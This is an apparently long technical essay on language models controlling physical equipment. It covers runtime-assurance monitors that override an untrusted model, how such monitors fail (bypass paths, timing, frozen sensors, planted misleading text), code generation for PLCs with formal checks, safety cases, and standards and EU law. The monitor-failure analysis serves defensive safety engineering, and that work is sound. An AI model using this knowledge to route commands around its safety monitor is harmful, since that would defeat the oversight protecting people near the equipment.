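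Runtime assurance is the broader term for software that overrides an unverified controller when it threatens safety. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with a case from May 2016 in which the unverified controller was a student pilot. The pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn in an F-16, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

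The designers of that system didn't need to explain why pilots lose consciousness. Hobbs and colleagues stress that the safety mechanism makes no assumptions about how the main controller works, so nobody has to verify the mechanism again when the controller changes. This suits language models, which developers replace often and whose internal workings nobody can read. An operator could change 160 to 155 in the English rule, or the designer could install a new model, and the 170.6 °C bound would still hold, but the tests of whether the oven heats properly would have to be repeated.

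*ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for judging industrial advice from language models, refers to Black-Box Simplex, a version of Simplex for controllers whose internals are unavailable. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses Simplex to restrict what a learned controller may do, without trying to make the controller fully verifiable.

A monitor saves the most effort when the safety rule is much simpler than the operating rule. For the thermostat, the monitor takes one line and the relay about three, so the monitor saves little. If the model also read an operator's notes about the load, it might be impossible to write the operating rule as code, but the monitor would still take one line.

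Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. Suppose, for example, that the monitor fails once in every 10,000 times it has to act. The oven would then overheat, on average, about once in 27 years if the model drove it toward the limit every day, but only once in 10,000 years if the model did so once a year.

### Keeping the monitor independent

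The guarantee also fails if the model's commands can reach the heater without passing through the monitor. Wan and colleagues explicitly assume that this cannot happen, and call the assumption "no bypass". In Simplex, when a subsystem has a safety unit, its untrusted programs can communicate with the outside only through that unit.

The monitor can also fail because of timing. If the software waits for the model's answer before it runs the monitor, a model that hangs also stops the monitor. Sha and colleagues suggest giving the safety unit a higher priority on the processor than the programs it monitors. For an oven, running the monitor on a separate small processor with its own clock would also keep it running when the model hangs.

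Under these conditions, Wan and colleagues prove that the chance of breaking the safety requirement over a whole run is at most

(sum over all steps of the chance that the accepted set contains an unsafe command) + (chance that the safety design itself fails)

This bound does not depend on the model. It holds even if someone replaces the model during the run with one designed to cause harm, so it also holds if an attacker plants misleading text in the notes or logs the model reads.

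The bound depends on the sensor. The oven monitor makes a fixed comparison with no randomness, so it never accepts an unsafe command if the reading is correct. Wan and colleagues point out that deterministic checks concentrate all the statistical risk in estimating the state of the plant.

They also prove that no check can fully escape this risk. Suppose two situations call for opposite decisions, such as an oven that is really at 151 °C and an overheating oven whose sensor has frozen at 151 °C. Let a be the chance of accepting a dangerous command, b the chance of withholding a useful one, and d a measure of how well the sensor data tells the two situations apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). Then

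a + b + d ≥ 1

If the monitor receives only the current reading, d is 0. A monitor that allows heating 99% of the time when the temperature really is 151 °C must then also allow it at least 99% of the time when the sensor is stuck at that reading.

A monitor that stores the previous reading can detect a frozen sensor and turn the heater off. Near 151 °C, the illustrative oven's temperature changes by about 1 °C or more at every step, so two identical readings in a row mean the sensor has frozen. This check would still miss a sensor that drifts slowly downward. A second sensor would reveal the drift, unless both drifted together.

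### Plants with no safe "off"

The oven is an easy case because turning the heater off always makes it cooler. In an aircraft, or a reactor that needs a cooling pump, switching off the actuator can cause an accident. Sha and colleagues' safety unit is meant for plants like these, which do not fail safely. It contains a working controller, which someone has to write.

Sha and colleagues' demonstration used an inverted pendulum, which falls over without constant correction. Audience members could change the control software while it ran and insert any bugs they liked. The researchers report that these changes could improve the control but never degrade it, because a trusted controller took over in time.

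"In time" is a stricter condition here than for the oven. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, the states that break no rule now, from the safe set, the states from which the system can go on obeying the rules. A car heading for a wall at 100 miles an hour from two feet away hasn't hit anything, but it is no longer safe. The oven also has a narrow range of such states. At 179.9 °C it is still below the 180 °C limit, but it will reach 180.3 °C because the heater takes one more step to turn off.

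The zone is wide for the pendulum. Suppose the trusted controller can recover from a tilt of up to 10° and switching to it takes a tenth of a second. Once a weight on a 0.5 m rod is falling freely, its tilt grows by about 56% in that time, so the monitor has to switch at about 6.4°. If the model's last command pushed the weight the wrong way, the monitor would have to switch earlier.

A better trusted controller therefore gives the untrusted one more freedom. Jäger and colleagues describe this dependence as the main limit of Simplex, since the untrusted controller can operate only in states from which engineers have certified that the trusted one can recover. On a plant with no safe shutdown state, a designer who wants to give a language policy wide freedom first needs a conventional controller that could almost do the job alone.

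### Letting the model change only the settings

The alternative is to keep the conventional controller and let the model change only its settings, within limits. This makes a request such as "less sensitive" easier to handle, because the model converts it once into two thresholds, for example 135 and 165 °C. A person can approve them, and the relay then uses the same thresholds at every step.

In *LLM-Enhanced Human-in-the-Loop MPC*, Pershing, Stone and colleagues built such a system around the same kind of two-heater laboratory device that Vyas and Mercangöz used. An operator typed a request, the model Gemma 3 12B proposed new settings for a predictive controller, and the operator approved or rejected them. When asked to prevent overshoot, the model raised a time constant from 30 to 60 seconds. The overshoot disappeared, but the heaters took longer to reach their target. The model also issued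 several commands that changed nothing.

Another request was to keep one temperature between 38 and 42 °C and its heater between 20 and 70% power. The heater stayed within its limits, but the temperature briefly rose above 42 °C. The controller treated the heater limits as absolute but only penalized temperatures outside the requested range. An operator could easily believe that the temperature limits were absolute too. The 20% minimum also kept the controller from turning the heater off when the temperature was too high. The approval step could not be expected to catch this problem, because the operator had asked for that minimum.

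Pershing and colleagues conclude that strict temperature limits need other methods. A monitor like the oven's is one such method, and limits on the settings are another if the controller enforces them strictly. For example, software could reject any upper threshold above 170 °C. The relay would then turn the heater off at 170 °C at the latest, so the oven would stay below 170.6 °C, the same ceiling as with the monitor. Unlike the monitor, however, limits on the settings don't guard against a faulty relay.

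A supervising language model also needs to be compared with simpler ways of choosing between controllers. In the heat pump study, GPT-4.1 scored 5.1% higher than the best single controller by choosing among the four proposals. But its prompt already listed the reward each proposal would earn in the next step. A one-line program could have picked the highest, and the results table doesn't include one. GPT-4.1 may have done better than such a program by using the price forecasts, but we can't tell from the published results.

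### The stability argument for supervision

Du and Chan give the most general argument that this arrangement is safe. They write the model's settings as the ideal settings plus an error, and assume that large errors are improbable. They then assume that a small error in the settings causes only a small change in the command:

size of change in command ≤ L × size of error in settings

where L is a fixed number. Finally, they assume that the conventional loop is input-to-state stable, meaning that a disturbance of limited size can push the plant only a limited distance from where it should be. Together, these assumptions imply that the model's errors move the plant by a limited amount, which depends on the size of the errors and the time between the model's updates.

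A heater with continuously variable power shows how this works. Suppose a conventional controller on the illustrative oven uses

heater power = 0.75 + 0.05 × (target − temperature)

With a target of 150 °C, the oven settles at 150 °C. If the model wrongly sets the target to 155 °C, the power at any given temperature rises by 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, unless the power is already near its maximum. The oven then settles at about 154.5 °C, so the 5 °C error in the target makes the oven about 4.5 °C too hot.

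Du and Chan call their argument a design template rather than a theorem because its assumptions have to be justified for each system. The coded relay doesn't meet one of these assumptions, because it has no fixed L. With the heater on and a reading of 160.0 °C, raising the upper threshold from 160.0 to 160.1 °C changes the command from 0 to 1, and an arbitrarily small change in the setting can likewise switch the heater fully on. The relay is still safe to supervise, because raising its upper threshold by e degrees raises the highest possible temperature by at most 0.98 × e, but showing this takes a separate argument about the oven.

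The assumption about large errors is harder to justify, because doing so would require measuring how often a particular model proposes bad settings in the situations where it will be used. Such measurements have the same limitations as any other reliability test. Strict limits on the settings avoid this problem by capping the error whatever the model does.

Du and Chan find that the surveyed systems rarely come with a formal stability proof, which they call the field's central open problem. In particular, researchers have hardly analysed what happens when a model keeps switching a plant between modes, although switching between two individually stable controllers can make a plant unstable. Du and Chan still rate supervision as the best available compromise between capability and guarantees. They find that direct control by a language model works better only "rarely", on slow plants that can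 tolerate the delay, and mainly as a way to find out what models can do.

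## What is lost when no code is generated

Du and Chan want to keep a conventional controller in the loop partly because engineers can prove things about it. Those proofs, and most other ways of checking a controller, start from its program. An English rule provides such a program only if it is first turned into code.

### A proof from three lines

As a program, the relay could look like this, where "elif" means "otherwise, if":

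```
if reading >= 160: command = 0
elif reading <= 140: command = 1
else: command = last_command
```

An engineer can prove from these lines that the heater is never on at or above 160 °C. If the reading is 160 or more, the first line sets the command to 0 and the program skips the other two. The argument covers both values of the last command and every possible reading, including those nobody has tested. In a real oven, a faulty compiler or a stuck heater switch could still leave the heater on above that limit, so the compiler and the switch need separate evidence.

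A failed proof is useful too, since it shows the engineer which line needs changing. If the engineer also wants the heater off whenever the reading is missing, the proof fails at the third line, because a "not a number" reading falls through to it and the last command may be 1.

"At or above 160 °C, turn the heater off" expresses the same requirement in English, but under a language policy no machine executes that sentence. It is only part of the text from which the model computes its scores for the next token. A proof would have to show that

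score of "1" < score of "0", for every prompt with a reading of 160 or more

The scores come from arithmetic on billions of parameters. No branch in that arithmetic corresponds to "at or above 160", so the engineer has no explicit condition to reason from, as there is in the first line of the program.

If one sensor reports tenths of a degree up to 200 °C, the engineer can instead test all 802 prompts that contain a reading of at least 160 °C. This establishes the property for that exact set-up, but not for a sensor with two decimal places. A monitor set at 160 °C would make the property provable, but only because the monitor doesn't depend on the model. With a similar line for 140 °C, the engineer would have programmed all of the relay's behavior except repeating the last command.

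### Seven ways to check a controller

| Activity | With the relay program | With a prompt and model weights | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Engineers read every instruction | Engineers can read the rule, but not how the model applies it | Review of the rule, plus tests of the model |
| Static analysis | A tool finds faults without running the program | Tools can analyse only the surrounding software | A search for gaps and conflicts in the rule |
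| Model checking | A tool proves a property or finds a counterexample | No practical method at this size | Exhaustive tests if inputs are few, or a verified monitor |
| Structural test coverage | Shows which branches the tests have run | Nearly complete after one prompt, and uninformative | Tests of each part of the rule and each boundary |
| Execution-time analysis | The longest path gives a bound | Time depends on tokens, memory and load | A token limit, measured times and a time-out |
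| Comparing versions | The edited line shows which commands change | Any command might change | Both versions run on the same prompts |
| Reproducing a fault | Engineers replay the inputs and find the faulty line | A replay usually repeats the command, but there is no faulty line | An archived model and logged probabilities |

Static analysis of code could report that the last command has no initial value. The thermostat paper proposes the nearest equivalent for a prompt, a formal check of the English rule, but that check does not cover the model.

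Model checking explores every state a program can reach. It works well for the relay, which has three branches and stores one digit, though large programs can have too many states to explore. Researchers have proved properties of small neural networks, but a model with 8 billion parameters is far too large for those methods in practice.

One easily overlooked loss is structural coverage, a measure of which parts of the code the tests have run. Readings of 130, 150 and 170 °C run all three lines of the relay's code. If a tester left out 130, a coverage tool would show that the line that turns the heater on had never run. A conventional language model performs nearly the same sequence of multiplications for every prompt of the same length, so one prompt runs almost all of the software without showing how the model would handle other readings. A tester can write a test for every part of the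 written rule, but the model may not divide the readings the way the rule does.

When an engineer changes 160 to 155 in the program, they can see from the code that the command changes only for readings from 155 to just below 160 °C with the heater on. The same edit to the prompt is just as small, but it might change any of the 4,002 answers. An update to the model is even harder to review, because the engineer can't tell from a list of a billion altered parameters how the heater will behave. Running both versions on the same prompts and comparing the answers is a good substitute for reading the change, and a complete substitute in the case of the one-sensor oven.

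After an incident, an engineer can rerun a generated program on the same inputs, step through it one instruction at a time, correct the faulty line and work out what else the correction affects. When the policy is written in natural language instead, rewording the rule might fix the fault, but the new wording could cause an error at a different sensor reading.

Another possible substitute is a program recovered from the controller's records. *Trace2ST* (2026) tries to recover such programs for industrial controllers by having language-model agents write candidates from recorded inputs and outputs. For the oven, the recovered program might be the relay itself. The program could match every record and still differ from the model at an unrecorded reading, so checking it would not verify the model. An engineer who trusted the recovered program would do better to run it instead of the model.

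### Programs that compile and programs that work

Most research on code generation in industry targets programmable logic controllers (PLCs), rugged computers that repeatedly read their inputs, run a program and set their outputs. In *LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024), a language model turned a description of a machine into a design, and the design into Structured Text, a standard PLC language. A compiler then checked the code for errors. The software gave the model one error at a time to correct, because a single mistake, such as a missing semicolon, can cause several error messages. Finally, a model checker called nuXmv tested the design against the requirements. An engineer could step in at any stage.

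In one example, the first draft of a program for a miniature warehouse let pressing a red button start the next movement. The corrected version also required that the machine was not already holding a component. Both conditions are valid code, so finding the omission required checking the program's behaviour as well as compiling it.

The abstract reports that the pipeline raised the "generation success rate" from 47% to 72%. This is the share of 40 test programs that compiled, whether or not they worked correctly. A program that swapped a relay's two commands would also compile. A panel of PLC programmers gave GPT-4's code 2.25 out of 10 for correctness without the pipeline and 7.75 with it.

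Another limitation was that the model checker examined a separate description of the design, written by the language model, rather than the Structured Text itself. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) object in *Agents4PLC* that the code may be wrong even if the design passes. In their system, a conventional tool called PLCverif translates the generated code into a form that a model checker can process. Language-model agents plan the program, write it and repair it when a check fails.

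The evaluation used 23 tasks with requirements that people had written and checked. With GPT-4o, every program compiled, but only 8 of the 16 easy tasks and 2 of the 7 medium ones passed. Without access to reference documents, the system passed 11 easy tasks but only 1 medium one. LLM4PLC passed at most 2 easy tasks and no medium ones, but this was a harsh test because the method is designed for human guidance and a script took the engineer's place.

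The paper defines a pass in two conflicting ways. One definition requires a program to compile and meet its functional requirements, while the other requires only that 80% of the generated code compiles. The second can't be right if all the programs compiled and half of them failed. The paper also reports a higher "verifiable rate" of about 68% on easy tasks, which is the share of programs the checker could process. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) quotes this figure when it compares systems, and a reader could easily mistake it for the share of programs that were correct.

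*AutoPLC* (2024) reports that 78% of programs, or about 18, passed formal verification on the same 23 tasks. These results all come from models released by 2024, and current models would probably fail less often. But a program can pass its checks and still fail once it controls a machine. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs generated programs against simulated plants and scores task success and safety violations separately. It also reports how often programs failed or violated a safety rule after passing a basic check of their form, inputs and outputs.

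### Proofs about the wrong map

A system that generates code can also leave the design of the controller to conventional software. *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications* (Bayat, Abate and colleagues, 2025) does this for a vehicle that has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. GPT-4o turned an English description into a few lines of code that specified the obstacles, the start and the target. A program called Dionysos then divided the map into small cells and computed steering commands guaranteed to take the vehicle to the target safely.

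That guarantee covers only the map that Dionysos receives. If GPT-4o puts an obstacle in the wrong place, the controller is guaranteed to avoid that place but not the real obstacle. A second GPT-4o agent therefore compared the code with the description and requested corrections. The team allowed only two rounds because in longer exchanges the first agent sometimes wrote incorrect code that looked valid enough to pass the checker.

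They wrote 20 problems and described each one in three ways:

| Method | Correct descriptions, out of 60 | Problems with at least one correct, out of 20 | Problems with all three correct, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o solves the problem directly | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-4o writes the specification | 34 | 14 | 9 |
| A second agent also checks it | 39 | 16 | 10 |

The abstract's improvement from 20% to 80% counts a problem as solved if any of its three descriptions worked. For an operator who describes a problem once, the more relevant figure is the full method's 65% success rate in the first column of results. None of the errors was a syntax error, so a compiler would not have caught them. The checking agent blocked most of the wrong specifications but let a few through, and the paper acknowledges that the overall method has no formal guarantee.

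The 20% does not measure the performance of a language policy either, because GPT-4o produced a path for the vehicle when it solved a problem directly. A language policy would follow a written steering rule and choose one command at a time.

### A limit on the risk of a wrong controller

*NL2RCtrl* (Bayat and Jungers, 2026) aims to limit the damage from a bad translation. A language model translates each English requirement into linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "never enter the purple region" or "stay in blue until you reach brown". It does this ten times, with random sampling so that the translations can differ. Software then groups the resulting formulas by meaning, ranks the groups by size, combines the top k, and designs a controller that has to satisfy all of them.

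For the oven, one translation might be "never above 160 °C" and another "never at or above 160 °C". A controller that satisfies the second also satisfies the first, so it is correct whichever the operator meant. If one translation required the heater to be on at 150 °C and another required it to be off, no controller could satisfy both, and the system would abstain.

A larger k gives more protection but makes abstention more likely. To choose k, Bayat and Jungers used 300 specifications whose intended meaning they knew. Each specification has a loss between 0 and 1, the share of its English versions for which the system issued a controller without being sure that it met the intended requirement. For a chosen risk limit α, they take the smallest k for which

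(total loss + 1) / 301 ≤ α

If no k satisfies this, the system always abstains. On 826 other specifications, they found:

| Method | Controller issued | Issued and possibly wrong | Possibly wrong, as a share of those issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 88.5% | 22.7% | about 26% |
| α = 25% | 89.5% | 22.9% | about 26% |
| α = 20% | 86.3% | 16.4% | about 19% |
| α = 15% | 84.6% | 13.5% | about 16% |
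| α = 10% | 0% | 0% | none issued |

The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the chance that an issued controller is wrong, which matters to someone who has just received one. It can exceed α because the guarantee limits only the chance that the system issues a controller and the controller is wrong. Some of the controllers counted as wrong may be harmless, since a controller can happen to meet a requirement that its formula doesn't guarantee.

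At α = 10%, the system protects the operator by never issuing a controller. Even when it combined all ten translations, the result failed to guarantee the intended requirement about 18% of the time. As with voting, the translations can share an error.

The guarantee also assumes that future requirements resemble the 300 used to choose k, and it applies on average, not to any particular requirement. A 15% limit is far too loose for an airliner, but it applies once to each controller design, before operation, when an engineer can still reject the design.

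### Moving the model from operation to design

A designer can also use simulation to choose between programs. *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search* (Bosio and Mueller, 2024) describes using a language model to write roughly 10,000 programs per run for swinging up a pendulum. Software tested each program in simulation and fed the better ones back to the model to improve. The best program was only a few lines long. When the pendulum is far from upright, the program pushes as hard as it can in the direction of motion. Within about 29° of upright, it switches to a simple formula based on the angle and speed.

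The program does only a little arithmetic per step, so the model's slowness doesn't matter once the search is over. Bosio and Mueller describe this as moving the black box from operation to design.

A short program also makes mistakes easier to find. The printed code reverses the sign of a sensor value before computing the angle, but the paper's mathematical version of the program omits the minus sign. Under the paper's own equation for the pendulum, that version would push the weight further from upright. A reader can find this discrepancy with pencil and paper, although a readable program may still fail to balance the pendulum from some starting states.

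The later paper *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues, 2025) found that models write the structure of a controller well but choose its numbers poorly. Letting a conventional optimiser set the numbers raised the score on a simulated four-legged robot from 62.1 to 181.3. Tuning a language policy this way would be slow. At 0.34 seconds per answer, 100 trial runs of 1,000 steps each would take more than nine hours for a single version of the rule.

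### When the program implements the wrong requirement

Generated code can correctly implement a misunderstood requirement. In one of Liu and colleagues' practical tests, the prompt asked for a program that decides whether to trigger a motor by comparing a "low pressure value" with 36464, but it didn't specify which side of the threshold should start the motor. The resulting program stops the motor below the threshold and starts it otherwise. The paper describes the input as a voltage, although the prompt calls it a pressure. The program may do what the team wanted, but the prompt isn't enough to confirm that.

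A model checker can't resolve this unless someone supplies the right property. If the user provides none, Liu and colleagues' system has a language model write the properties too, so the same misunderstanding can appear in both the program and its test. A property can also be true but too weak. In another of their examples, a light should be on only when one button is pressed and a second is not. The property in the paper only requires the light to be on in that case, so a program that never turned the light off would also satisfy it.

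*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) makes the general objection that formal checks catch only what engineers thought to check for. This is right, and it limits any claim that generated code is "verified". It also applies to tests of a language policy, which compare the policy's commands with those somebody judged correct.

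The two routes differ in when an error occurs and who can see it. A code generator that fails on half its tasks can be safer than a language policy that gives the right command on 99.9% of its steps, because many of the generator's failures are programs that don't compile or don't pass a check, and these never reach the heater. At one command a minute, the language policy sends about 1.4 wrong commands a day straight to the heater.

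When code is generated, the important number is therefore the share of wrong programs that pass every check. The PLC papers don't report it. The studies by Bayat and colleagues and by Bayat and Jungers come closer, because both compare accepted results with a known correct answer and find that some are wrong. A wrong program that passes repeats its mistake whenever the same conditions recur, but engineers can examine the program, and once they correct it, the correction stays in place.

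### What a language policy might do better

One advantage of the five-line English rule is that an oven operator who doesn't program could follow it more easily than generated code. Even specialists don't always find generated code pleasant to read. In the ratings that Fakih and colleagues collected, GPT-4's code scored 6.1 out of 10 for maintainability, and code from the smaller Code Llama model scored 4.75. But the code-generating route also begins with an English rule, which the operator can keep beside the program. If the two disagree, the program determines what the heater does, so someone has to compare them after each edit.

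A language policy might also respond sensibly to a situation that the rule's writers did not foresee, such as the −40 °C reading from a broken sensor. But to do so, the model would have to depart from the written rule, and every test of the language policy counts that as an error. Once someone has thought of the broken sensor, a line of code handles it more reliably.

Obi and colleagues use a language model's general knowledge to check a command before a robot acts on it. Given "bring the hot coffee to my daughter", for example, the model lists possible hazards and important missing facts, which might include the daughter's age. Fixed rules then authorise the command, reject it or refer it to a person. If the model identifies a hazard for which nobody has written a safety condition, the robot doesn't proceed. The model can still overlook a hazard, but it can't approve the command itself.

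The case for a language policy is strongest when the input includes an operator's notes, for example that the load is delicate. Even then, a program could ask the model only whether the note calls for gentle heating, and use an upper threshold of 150 °C for yes and 160 °C for no. The model might misread the note and spoil the load, but an engineer could still prove from the program that the heater is never on at or above 160 °C, whichever answer the model gives.

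## Safety standards, regulation and the evidence they ask for

A proof that a program never heats the oven at or above 160 °C is only part of the evidence needed to approve the oven. Whoever approves it also has to know that the sensor works, that the heater's switch opens and that nobody will replace the program after approval. A safety case combines this evidence in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

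### A safety case for a language-run heater

The engineer begins with a top claim, which must state the system, its use and the harm to avoid. Suppose the example oven dries solvent-soaked parts, and the vapour could catch fire above 180 °C. The top claim might be that this oven, when drying these parts, will exceed 180 °C no more than once in 500 years. The 500-year figure is invented, and a real one would depend on how many people could be hurt.

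A hazard analysis then lists the ways the claim could fail. The heater could stay on because the model keeps answering 1, answers stop arriving, the sensor's reading freezes or the switch sticks. The oven could also stay too cold, in which case the parts may come out wet and give off flammable vapour in the next room.

The engineer breaks the top claim into smaller ones until some evidence bears directly on each, and records any gaps. For a language policy on a local computer, with one sensor and no safety monitor, the argument about overheating could look like this:

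| Claim | Available evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The English rule requires "off" at every reading of 160 °C or more | Review of the text | None |
| The model obeys the rule | A test of all 4,002 prompts | Omits missing and impossible readings unless the engineer adds them |
| Commands in service match those in the test | Repeated runs on several days and after restarts | No evidence for conditions nobody tried |
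| Answers arrive in time | Measured answer times | No proven worst case, and no protection if the program crashes |
| The sensor is accurate and the heater obeys | Component failure data and inspections | A single stuck switch defeats the argument |
| Nobody changes the set-up without a retest | Records and access controls | Depends on people following the procedure |

All six claims have to hold. The fourth has the most obvious gap, because if the program crashes while the heater is on, nothing turns it off. A time-out could, but it would have to run independently of the program, so it would be a small safety monitor. The second claim is well supported only because an oven with one sensor has few enough prompts to test them all.

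As published, the thermostat experiment would supply little of this evidence. Its representative run supports the second claim only for the readings that occurred in that run. The published account doesn't give the model's exact version, so an assessor couldn't tell which controller the claim is about.

### The same case with a separate monitor

Suppose the engineer adds a monitor with its own sensor, processor and switch that cuts the power at 170 °C. The monitor keeps the oven below about 171 °C whatever the model outputs. To argue that the oven won't overheat, the engineer no longer needs any claim about the English rule, the model's obedience or its speed.

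The safety case must instead show that the monitor's one-line program is correct, that its sensor is accurate, that its switch can open, and that no command can reach the heater by another path. Engineers can support these claims with the methods they already use for conventional equipment.

The model now only regulates the temperature, so most of its mistakes would only spoil a load. Mistakes that leave parts wet are the exception, because a monitor that cuts the power can't keep the oven warm. A second safeguard could cover these, such as a door lock that opens only after the oven has spent an hour above 130 °C. Without a second safeguard, part of the safety case would still depend on the language model.

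### Integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety functions that rely on electrical or programmable equipment. A safety function is an action that prevents or limits a hazard, such as cutting the power at 170 °C. The standard defines four safety integrity levels, each with a range of target failure rates:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often |
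|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The monitor's level depends on how often the model drives the oven to 170 °C:

dangerous overheatings per year = times per year the monitor has to act × chance that it fails

If the model does this once a year, the monitor may fail one time in 500, which is level 2. If the model does it once in 11 years, the monitor may fail about one time in 44, which is level 1.

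For an ordinary controller, IEC 61508 doesn't allow a claim below 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 11 years, unless the controller itself meets the standard's requirements for safety equipment. Supporting a claim of 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence would take about 34 years of operation in which the model never drove the oven to the limit. This is a lot of evidence to collect just to reduce by one the safety integrity level required of a device with a one-line program.

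A designer can also assume the worst about the model, so that the monitor has to act every day. The second set of targets then applies, which limits the monitor's own dangerous failures per hour. One dangerous failure in 500 years is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is again level 2. If a level 2 monitor meets this figure, the designer can make the argument about overheating without evidence about the model's reliability.

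Without a monitor, the language policy itself would have to meet level 2, and a measured failure rate would not be enough to show that it did. The numerical targets apply to random hardware failures, such as a worn switch. A software fault recurs whenever the same conditions recur, so IEC 61508 sets out techniques for specifying, writing and testing software, with stricter recommendations at higher levels. Many of these techniques, such as static analysis and structural coverage, require code.

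### Tracing a requirement to code

DO-178C, the standard for software in civil aircraft, grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. At level A, developers have to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They also have to trace the code back to the requirements, which exposes functions that no requirement calls for.

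At level A, tests must also execute every statement and show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the line "if the reading is missing or at least 170, send 0" in a monitor's program, three tests are enough: a reading below 170, a missing reading and a reading of 170 or higher.

Under a language policy, an engineer can trace the heater requirement "off at or above 160" to a sentence in the prompt, but from there only to the model as a whole. Tracing from the model back to the requirements is harder, because the same parameters also let the model translate French and write poems, which no heater requirement covers.

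DO-178C and IEC 61508 have no legal force of their own. Aviation regulators accept DO-178C as a way to show that software meets their rules, and IEC 61508 becomes binding mainly through contracts or rules that refer to it.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, addresses three uses of AI, each of which matches a design for the oven. AI can be part of a safety function, as when a language model alone must keep the oven below its limit. A conventional safety function can guard equipment that AI controls, as the monitor does. AI can also help develop a safety function, as in the code-generating design.

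TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. In *ISO/IEC TR 5469*, the certification company Nemko describes it as a foundation for the TS 22440 series, which will set requirements. DIN, the German standards body, lists the same three uses for the first part of TS 22440 on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, and specifies that engineers should use that part alongside existing functional safety standards. It would therefore supplement IEC 61508 rather than replace it.

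Language models appear to be within the scope of the series *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, since BSI, the British standards body, says the series applies to all types of AI technology unless otherwise specified. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, so it could still change.

### European law

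Two binding EU laws are relevant, and which one matters depends partly on how the oven is built. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or the Machinery Regulation, defines most machinery as a powered assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves. An oven with a conveyor would meet this definition, but one with only a heating element seems not to. The regulation excludes household appliances that other EU rules cover, and machines designed for temporary use in laboratory research.

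It defines source code as the installed software, written in a programming language so that it is "unambiguous and understandable to humans". A language policy has nothing that fits this definition. The English rule may be understandable, but it isn't written in a programming language, and the model's parameters aren't understandable to humans.

For some machine-learning components, the manufacturer can't approve its own product. A European Parliament summary lists six categories that require assessment by an outside body, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. A model with fixed parameters doesn't evolve in service, so a manufacturer might argue that this category doesn't cover it. The testing company Intertek (2025) disagrees, arguing that the evolution happened during training and shows up in operation. On that reading,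 most machine-learning safety components would need outside assessment. Intertek's reading stretches the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving", and testing companies benefit from more testing. Even so, a manufacturer would be unwise to rely on the narrower reading without an official answer.

The second law is the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. In July 2026, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, changed the Act's definition of a safety component. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or performance doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

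This test makes nearly the same distinction as the two safety cases. Without a monitor, a model that keeps answering 1 could start a fire, so it is a safety component even if its maker describes it as a thermostat. With a monitor, the maker can argue that a failure would only spoil the load. The new provisions don't specify whether to assume the other safeguards are working when judging the model's failure, and the oven's classification could depend on this.

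Even then, an AI safety component is "high-risk", and subject to the Act's detailed requirements, only if the product it is part of needs an outside assessment. For machinery, the omnibus moves these requirements out of the AI Act. The European Commission has to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, such as those on risk management, data quality, logs, human oversight and accuracy. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer should then need one conformity assessment instead of two.

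The dates below combine the omnibus with a guide by the safety equipment maker Pilz (2023), which gives the date for the Machinery Regulation:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation becomes mandatory, replacing an older directive |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements apply to the uses listed in the AI Act itself |
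| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements apply to AI in regulated products, and the machinery versions must apply by then |

In October 2026, the detailed high-risk requirements don't yet bind the maker of a language-run oven. When they do, the data rules may cause the most trouble, because they require developers to use training, validation and testing data of adequate quality. An oven maker that downloads Llama 3 can choose good test data, but it can't access most of the text Meta used for training.

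The AI Act partly deals with this by requiring the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. But this requirement is not on the list of AI Act provisions that the Commission must carry over to machinery, so a machine builder may have to negotiate for the information without a specific legal right to it.

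### Advice from security agencies

The most direct official statement about language models is advice in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies for operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance says that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because it may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information.

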